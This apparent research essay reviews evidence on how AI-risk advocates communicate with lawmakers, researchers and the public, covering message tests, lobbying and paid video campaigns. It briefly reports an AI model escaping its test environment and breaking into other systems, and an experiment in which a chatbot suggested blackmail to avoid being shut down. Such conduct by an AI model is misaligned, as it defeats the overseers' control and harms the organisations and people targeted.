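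Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that hedged messages fail to win even modest measures, because people notice that something is off. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have survived with milder wording. Soares noticed instead that opponents of regulation were discussing AI like any other young industry, with Ted Cruz talking about competition with China and J. D. Vance about rules that protect established companies. He thinks listeners assumed that the bill's supporters had another motive, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports.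 He concedes that he and the drafter each interpreted the episode to fit what they already believed.

He has somewhat better evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a striking result for a book with that title, although the sample is very small and MIRI chose whom to ask. Most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time of writing no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public. The drafter of SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but noted that success in 2025 did not mean the same approach would have worked in 2023.

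Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which he thinks people can do politely. He would be content for a speaker to tell a senator "you don't have to agree with me" and then give their honest view. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed with speaking plainly but not with presenting concerns as obvious. Listeners who find such a claim new or doubtful may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid, and they lose the chance to ask why anyone believes it. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend something was obvious if they thought it wasn't.

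### How the press heard Yudkowsky's proposal

Journalists can distort a candid statement, as Yudkowsky found after writing for TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter published that day called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

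He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large chip clusters that companies use for training, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he thought the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to treat preventing extinction from AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

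Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. At the White House, a reporter read out the prediction that everyone would die and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". She laughed and remarked on his delivery, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The Independent reported that several other people in the room laughed too.

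Yudkowsky published a clarification on 31 March, saying that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons against anyone. He had meant that a country might retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on its data centre. This is a fair reading of what he wrote, and people who accused him of advocating nuclear strikes were wrong. At least one person in the movement's own discussions made the same accusation and withdrew it after rereading the article. But the Vice headline was a crude version of a ranking he had made, and he had proposed an act of war against countries that had not signed any agreement. He agreed with critics that this would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only the countries that join them.

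Yudkowsky included the airstrikes on principle. He argued that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that a writer who asks for them should admit this. Most people who call for an AI treaty don't mention force, and readers don't usually think them dishonest for leaving it out. Yudkowsky was therefore candid about two separate things: how bad he thought the danger was and how governments would enforce the remedy. The enforcement clause gave reporters a much better headline than the danger did, and critics could treat it as a call for violence.

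Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discussed attacks on AI projects. The paper presents superintelligence as a matter of national security, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. The steps it discusses escalate from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and it describes them in the language of deterrence that defence officials already use. Some people in the movement think Yudkowsky could have kept more readers by making his case this way. They may be right, but wording is not the only difference, since Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and the paper is about rival states deterring each other.

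### What British lawmakers did after plain briefings

There is more evidence about officials than about any other audience, and most of it comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by ControlAI policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three of them signed a statement about extinction, although people had warned ControlAI that no lawmaker would.

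The briefings were candid but carefully designed. García Martínez first shows lawmakers the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and lets them read the names. If she opened by asserting the risk herself, she would have to prove it on her own authority. She then explains what worries the signatories. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe. She also brings polls and newspaper articles, since lawmakers want to know whether voters care. Politicians are usually too polite to call an idea stupid, so she judges their support only by actions, such as signing the statement or introducing her to a colleague.

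Later figures are better still. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) gives more than 110 British supporters by March 2026 and a success rate of about one in two. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) reports 125 supporters by 5 May, 93 of them in Westminster, and a success rate of 48.5 per cent among lawmakers who did not support the campaign before their meeting.

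ControlAI or people close to it produced all these numbers. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclose this. The supporters' names are public, so outsiders can check the count, but they cannot check the success rate. At 48.5 per cent, the roughly 160 one-to-one meetings reported would give only about 78 signatures. The other signatures presumably came from joint meetings or from people who signed without being persuaded in a meeting. ControlAI attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents.

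Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI first wrote to every parliamentarian, so the share who have signed, about 8.9 per cent, is a better guide to its reach than its success rate in meetings.

Nobody has given a cautious briefing to a similar group of lawmakers for comparison. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which shows how fast campaigns can collect names, but none of the eight tested a milder version of ControlAI's message. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained about 45. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate change act had a far larger staff and collected about 118 signatures a year on a parliamentary motion, though signing a motion commits an MP to very little.

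The wording of the statement also matters, because a lawmaker could sign it while privately thinking extinction very unlikely. Signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. ControlAI thus combined a frank account of the danger with a fairly moderate request. Its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced, is much closer to what it wants. The number of supporters who publicly back the bill would be a stronger test of their conviction, even though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

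The briefings are evidence against the common fear that talking about extinction will shut an organisation out of politics. They don't show whether candour works better than caution. ControlAI could test that by randomly choosing which lawmakers hear about extinction and which hear only about more familiar risks. It would need roughly 135 lawmakers in each group to reliably detect a difference between a third signing and half signing. ControlAI is unlikely to run this test, because it would have to give half the lawmakers a briefing that it considers misleading.

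### Jargon, probabilities and technical readers

Machine-learning researchers differ from other audiences because they can judge the technical argument for themselves. MIRI says it values them because only they can hold it to a high standard. Soares reports that most people working in AI declined to comment on his book, though some may have declined out of concern about their employers. In a small 2022 study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety. They preferred pieces written for researchers, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical. A plain statement of the worst case is therefore unlikely to persuade this group by itself, and the long philosophical essays that many people in the movement learned from may not help either.

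Lawmakers have the opposite difficulty with technical language. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She avoids terms like "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", partly because politicians who back a campaign have to be able to explain why in their own words. Research on the general public supports her approach. In an experiment Hillary Shulman and colleagues reported in 2020, about 650 American adults read short passages about technologies such as self-driving cars. Those who read jargon-filled versions felt less informed and less interested in science, and giving them definitions made no difference. Advocates who define "RSI" or "x-risk" may therefore still lose their audience's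 interest.

Soares complains that members of the movement get lost in arguments about whether the chance of AI killing everyone is over 90 per cent or "only" about 25. Someone who believes the higher number then gives outsiders a hesitant answer, for fear of seeming overconfident to colleagues, even though either number would be an astonishing level of risk for any other technology. He also criticises people who think the danger is large but argue that even a tiny chance of catastrophe deserves attention. Most listeners have learned to ignore that kind of argument, since it could justify almost anything, and one commenter had found that many critics of effective altruism believe it is the movement's whole case. This criticism does not apply to people who really do think the chance is tiny, and commenters reminded Soares that such people exist, including informed sceptics who put it at about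 1 per cent.

Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty does little harm to trust. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this on 5,780 people, using figures on subjects like unemployment and migration. One of the experiments involved readers of the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly. Vague verbal warnings, such as saying that the true figure could be higher or lower, lowered trust more. A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice in the same year found that quantified ranges generally had neutral or positive effects, while disagreement among experts usually had negative ones.

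Nobody can measure a probability of doom by taking a sample, as they can with unemployment. One AI safety researcher dismisses such estimates as numbers "pulled out of a hat". A listener who hears 1 per cent from one expert and 90 per cent from another will also notice the disagreement first, and the review found disagreement to be harmful. Advocates are probably safer giving a rough range, explaining its basis and mentioning that experts differ than leading with a single figure.

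PauseAI tells its members to emphasise uncertainty and never to say that AI will take over, only that there is a significant chance of things going wrong soon. This message is more cautious than Yudkowsky's, but it is honest for anyone who is unsure. A member who shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty would have to hide it, which would break the rule against self-censorship.

### Experts and party politics

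PauseAI also forbids partisan politics and takes no position on anything outside AI. In 2026 a former physicist who now works on ControlAI's messaging argued that every AI safety expert should do the same in public. He wrote that audiences expect influencers to have opinions on everything but listen to professionals for their expertise. An expert who takes sides on an unrelated controversy loses listeners on the other side, gains almost nothing, and gives AI companies an easy way to dismiss both that expert and the next one. His example was a conversation in which Hinton turned to general politics and Senator Bernie Sanders, who probably agreed with him, kept steering him back to AI.

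Some readers thought this advice was outdated, because public trust in neutral experts has fallen and influencers shape elections. One added that people are good at guessing an expert's politics anyway. During the Covid pandemic, some doctors warned against gatherings but made an exception for protests whose cause they supported. This reader thought the doctors would have lost less trust if they had openly separated their medical judgement from their political one. Another reader suggested that it might be fine for experts to take sides, as long as each side had some. The reply was that the movement has few public figures, and that the expert will be the first informed person many listeners hear on the subject.

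In a study published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. Some statements only gave information and others called for action. The scientist's credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. It held up in the other five cases, including when he called for limits on carbon emissions from power plants. So scientists can apparently argue for policies in their own field without losing much credibility, though some policies are riskier than others.

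Endorsing a candidate damages credibility much more. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In a survey of more than 4,000 Americans, published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told a randomly chosen group about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for its articles on vaccines less often when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement changed few people's minds about the candidates. *Nature* is an institution, and a single AI researcher might do less damage, but the result weakens the case for having experts on each side, because the endorsement lost much more trust among one candidate's supporters than it gained among the other's.

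## What tested messages do to public opinion

A lawmaker in a briefing can ask questions for 45 minutes, while most other people only see a headline or a short video. Even so, a message can affect them in at least four ways. It can convince more of them that the danger is real. It can win support for a policy, such as mandatory safety tests. It can raise salience, so that people who already agree start to care about AI as much as they care about rents or hospitals. Or it can lead them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a legislator.

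A message that does one of these things may do none of the others. In a 2023 poll, 59 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pollsters then asked a new sample of people who disagreed why they did. The most common reason, given by 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more. Only 23 per cent said that AI would not cause extinction, and about 3 per cent called the idea science fiction. More evidence that superintelligence is possible would do little to persuade those who think other problems matter more.

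People's actions are particularly hard to predict from their opinions. In recent experiments on other topics, persuasive AI systems raised the share of people who signed real petitions by almost 20 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Many tests of messages about AI risk nevertheless measure only attitudes, probably because an online survey can do this in a few minutes.

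### Estimates of the danger

People's estimates of the danger from AI rise fairly easily, at least briefly. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes early tests by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers. In each of ten surveys, 50 American or Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video about it and answered again. Across all 500 participants, the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

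These tests had no control group. People who answer the same question before and after an alarming video can usually guess what the researchers hope to see, so some of the rise may come from politeness. Wildeford, who made the case for rationing weirdness points, warned that users of the survey platform were unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Another reader noticed that a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking had done especially well and credited Hawking's reputation. Someone else replied that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the clip was an interview with a documentary maker, James Barrat. The ten items differed in length, format, speaker and argument, so nobody can tell from the results whether Hawking's reputation made the difference.

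Three years later, a talk at Harvard produced a shift of about the same size. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an evening when Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed an anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges they chose, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

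Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one. Careless answering is a poor explanation for the rise, because it would have produced roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. Social pressure is a better explanation, since these people had just spent an hour listening to Soares argue for the higher answer. Soares also co-wrote the study, which had no control group, so an independent replication with one would be useful. The audience was also atypical, since 93 per cent agreed before the talk that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

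People who knew less about the subject raised their estimates more. The 15 who had heard only a little about it raised them by 12 points on average, the 31 with moderate knowledge by 10, and the 32 who knew a great deal by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

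Reading about catastrophe can have more uneven effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether users or developers are to blame for harms, and on whether AI will replace human workers, hardly changed. The results were inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the movement's main worry. Hou and colleagues repeated the question about society word for word, but they asked different questions about testing and control before and after, so some of the drop in confidence in testing may come from the change of questions.

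The packet was a side test in a larger experiment on wording. The other 718 participants read about language models or recommendation systems, described with or without human-like language. One human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while its counterpart referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Critics have long worried that human-like phrases give people an inflated idea of what AI can do. When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last. Campaigners can probably worry a little less about writing that a model "wants" something, although the experiment tested only one reading session, not years of exposure to such language.

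### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics fear that people persuaded by the movement's messages about extinction may stop caring about biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument and attributes versions of it to the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Gebru sees talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

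Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the psychological part of this argument. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in similar prose.

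The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about present harms was inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop is the study's best evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Whatever people read, they thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

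The study's title slightly overstates its results, which are stronger evidence against a large, reliable distraction effect than against a small one. The study also tested individuals, who answered questions immediately after reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that such a finding doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry with limited staff could neglect algorithmic bias even if voters cared about it as much as before. A forum essay, *attention on existential risk from ai*, accepts that institutions have finite attention but denies that resources for one kind of risk must come at the expense of the other. Settling that disagreement would require tracking budgets and staff over several years.

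### Asking people what would make them act

The main evidence against using extinction headlines comes from research on which messages people say would make them act. A campaigner might otherwise see no reason to avoid these headlines if they change beliefs without much damage to other concerns.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

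The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In the simplest form of scoring, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. In a sample of this size, each message would appear about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as best 1,400 times and as worst 700 times (invented numbers), it would score 0.2.

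MaxDiff is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if they saw them one at a time. But every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero and some theme has to come last. The ranking would be the same whether the six themes led 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 people in a hundred to sign a petition or the same numbers in a million. A campaigner can use the ranking to decide which message to try first, but not to judge whether any of them is worth sending. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a comparison group that saw no messages, or check whether anybody acted.

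Each theme's score also depended on just three sentences. One mental health message, about a chatbot that seemed a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality, scored so badly that it lowered a theme that would otherwise have been about average. Better sentences might have helped existential risk too, although most groups ranked it last or second to last. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth out of six. Philip Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now campaign on AI, and the paper uses the ranking to argue for starting with everyday harms.

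People can also be wrong about what would motivate them. LSE's *how climate movements can use social media* describes a trial in which people said that gentle, polite messages about the climate would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. Messages about extinction might likewise do better or worse in practice than people expect.

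Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

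A signature is better evidence than a stated intention. But the post gives a single figure for the whole sample, so readers cannot tell which harm prompted people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything. Few Britons needed persuading, since the post also reports that 89 per cent of them want an independent AI regulator. When the lab was raising money for the research on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, it warned that messages which work in an experiment might not mobilise anyone outside it.

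Extinction came last in both countries, and the result is harder to dismiss because the two tests used different methods. The results for jobs differed more. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include environmental harm as a theme, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten jobs in America too. Their focus groups also suggest caution about jobs, because people cared a great deal about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

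None of this measures salience, which Trippenbach and colleagues estimated from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement on extinction risk came out, and barely changed around the international safety summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues call search data illustrative but limited, because such interest can fade as quickly as it rises.

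### Why a real incident may help

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction should be a hard subject for public messages. People avoid thinking about death. They also underestimate exponential growth, which makes fast progress in AI sound unbelievable, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI.

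An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that the paper credits with changing public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences then knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War, so they could relate the film to something real. This is reasonable, but it makes the explanation depend mostly on the third reason. If people can face a film about nuclear war once they have something to compare it with, fear of death is not much of an obstacle by itself.

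Focus groups held in the summer of 2026 also fit the third reason best. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their moment-by-moment reactions to a script. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an AI model got out of its test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger, which had sounded like conjecture in July, now sounded plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

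Engagious reports no sample size or scores, so readers cannot check its claim that the effect was "sizable". It also changed other parts of the script. The new version replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction. The incident was probably the most important change, but the test cannot separate its effect from that of the others. The July result is still useful to campaigners who quote company leaders, because it suggests that such quotations may fail with half of their audience.

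The same groups supported six specific policies, including government tests of AI systems and a way to turn them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. A campaign for a particular law may therefore not need to change people's beliefs about extinction first. Participants also heard a script against regulation that promised gains in health, food and the economy, and mostly did not believe it. But Engagious chose those arguments, and an industry group with $100 million could presumably find more convincing ones.

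Making a danger feel close does not always win support for action against it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two other subjects, in which people used an AI system to help them write a story about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

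Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with people who had read a ready-made story on the same subject. Writing made the two problems feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, so the average writer felt closer to the problem than about 64 per cent of the readers did. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but by only 0.16 for science funding. When they compared the writers with people who had written about something unrelated, the effect on support for science funding was small enough to be due to chance.

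Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They measured support differently in the two experiments, though, so the results are not strictly comparable. If they are right that less polarising subjects produce bigger effects, AI may be a promising subject for now. In a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that people know little about AI and are pessimistic about its effect on jobs, but that it has not become strongly polarising. Limited knowledge may also help campaigners. In both writing experiments, as at Harvard, people who knew less about the subject tended to change their views more. But participants did not hear from an organised opponent on any of these subjects, and opponents can also reach people who are new to a subject.

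### Where the results conflict

Talks, videos and headlines about extinction raise people's estimates of the danger, yet people rank extinction last when they choose between reasons to act. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. Someone could raise her estimate of extinction from 10 to 17 per cent and still think that a message about her children would be more likely to get her to ring a senator. The belief studies also compare an extinction message with no message, or with the same person's earlier answer, while MaxDiff compares it with its strongest rivals.

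Polls conflict on whether public worry about losing control of AI has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people have steadily worried about this, while the forum post on the British trial credits the Seismic Foundation with finding that the concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The trends probably differ because the polls used different questions. Until someone reconciles them, neither is good evidence that years of talk about extinction have succeeded or failed with the public.

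One experiment could answer much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive a message about extinction, a message about a present harm, an account of a real incident or nothing at all. They would then measure all four outcomes, count real actions separately for each group, and ask again a month later. They would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in petition signing from 10 per cent without a message to 12 per cent with one. That is more people than took part in the entire British trial, but the experiment would cost little compared with what the movement now spends on videos.

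### Paying for attention

AI safety groups used to produce most of their own videos, and few people watched them. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views across 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One video that it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supports about a dozen experienced creators on condition that 60 per cent of what they make in that time is about AI's effects on society.

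Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* proposes a way to compare this spending. It estimates the minutes people spend watching a video by multiplying its views, its length and the average share watched. It then adjusts for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveys its message and how well that message fits the movement's aims, and divides by the cost. One forum reader applied the calculation, without the adjustments, to a 27-minute film with 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of the film, people watched about 4.6 million minutes in total, or 228 minutes for each dollar of the $20,000 prize it had won. The reader was guessing at both the share watched and whether the prize covered the film's cost.

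The adjustments depend even more on judgement. Halving the weight for an audience's quality halves a channel's score, and no outsider can check which weight is right. One creator ranked well partly because of a survey in which about 50 people answered questions about their favourite AI safety creators. Such a survey may be sensible if the aim is to recruit researchers, since many people in the field first came to the subject through that creator's videos, but it is much less informative about voters. Other readers remarked that even a perfect version of this measure would capture the cost of attention but not its effects.

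Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an appeal for applicants to a similar programme, puts the going rate at about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar. At that price, the Future of Life Institute's monthly budget would buy 12 million minutes, or ten minutes each for 1.2 million people at about eight cents per person. Each letter to a legislator would then cost about $83 if one viewer in a thousand wrote one, but more than $8,000 if only one in 100,000 did. The viewing figures don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

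Judging videos by views may also reward the wrong things. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. By Manifund's basic measure, this was an enormous improvement. People who worry about fidelity would call it a step towards the headline "scientists expect robots to rebel", even though the detail was real.

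Creators bring the movement audiences it would otherwise miss. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, has a following that is about 70 per cent women, with many viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora. She mostly discusses AI in relation to work. But a sponsor cannot be sure that a creator shares its views. Hank Green, the science presenter behind SciShow, did a paid collaboration with ControlAI. He said afterwards that he takes a range of opinions seriously and leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us", which may well make his viewers trust him more.

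Sponsors could learn more at little expense by giving each video its own link to a petition or a form for writing to legislators, and publishing how many people used each link. The counts would miss anyone who acted weeks later or voted differently, but they would show whether a video about jobs, a video about extinction and a video with "murder" in the title lead different numbers of people to sign or write.

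## How private access becomes policy, and why it provokes distrust

A campaign video may have to reach thousands of people before one of them writes to a legislator, while an adviser in that legislator's office can suggest a clause in an afternoon. The insider strategy therefore appeals to a small movement, but it also makes outsiders suspicious, because voters seldom learn who suggested the clause or who paid the adviser.

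### From a grant to a rule

The route to policy usually begins with a donor who funds expertise. In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked on technology policy in President Biden's White House, and in 2022 he became head of RAND, a much larger think tank that advises the American government. He also sat for a time on the advisory board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

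Horizon handles the next step, placing experts where officials will use them. It trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year posts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* lists Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense and RAND among the hosts, and names Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder. Open Philanthropy also ran a similar fellowship, whose 2022 cohort cost $2,869,940 according to Good Ventures' grant record, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*.

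Few congressional offices can afford a machine-learning specialist, so they welcome a fellow whose salary comes from elsewhere. The fellow briefs the legislator, comments on drafts and suggests whom to invite to a hearing. Somebody with authority then has to adopt the advice, and the resulting rule or institution has to survive the next government. Fellows have little control over either step.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. This is good evidence that Horizon's fellows go on to policy careers, although people who apply for a policy fellowship probably wanted such careers anyway. The retention rate doesn't show whether the fellows changed any policy.

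### Why officials listen to experts

Political scientists have studied this kind of influence for decades. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim.

In his account, officials who face a new technical problem may not know what their own interests are. Before governments could negotiate over the ozone layer, somebody had to explain what was damaging it and what a ban would achieve. Experts who provide such explanations influence what officials want. If the experts also gain power inside ministries and agencies, their influence can last.

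The AI safety movement fits most of this definition, but critics dispute its expertise. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine that, instead of paying aeronautical engineers to study drones hitting passenger jets, funders had paid new graduates and eccentric bloggers who worried about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying the drones. The comparison is unfair to Hinton and other eminent scientists who share the movement's fears. But aviation experts can point to accidents they have investigated or prevented, and nobody has a comparable record with superintelligence.

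Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that such experts lose their authority if their policy goals seem to come from anything other than their knowledge. People lose their main reason to listen to an expert who seems to serve a donor, whereas a lobbyist can openly serve a client and still be useful to a legislator.

### The American executive order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 is an example of private access becoming policy. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

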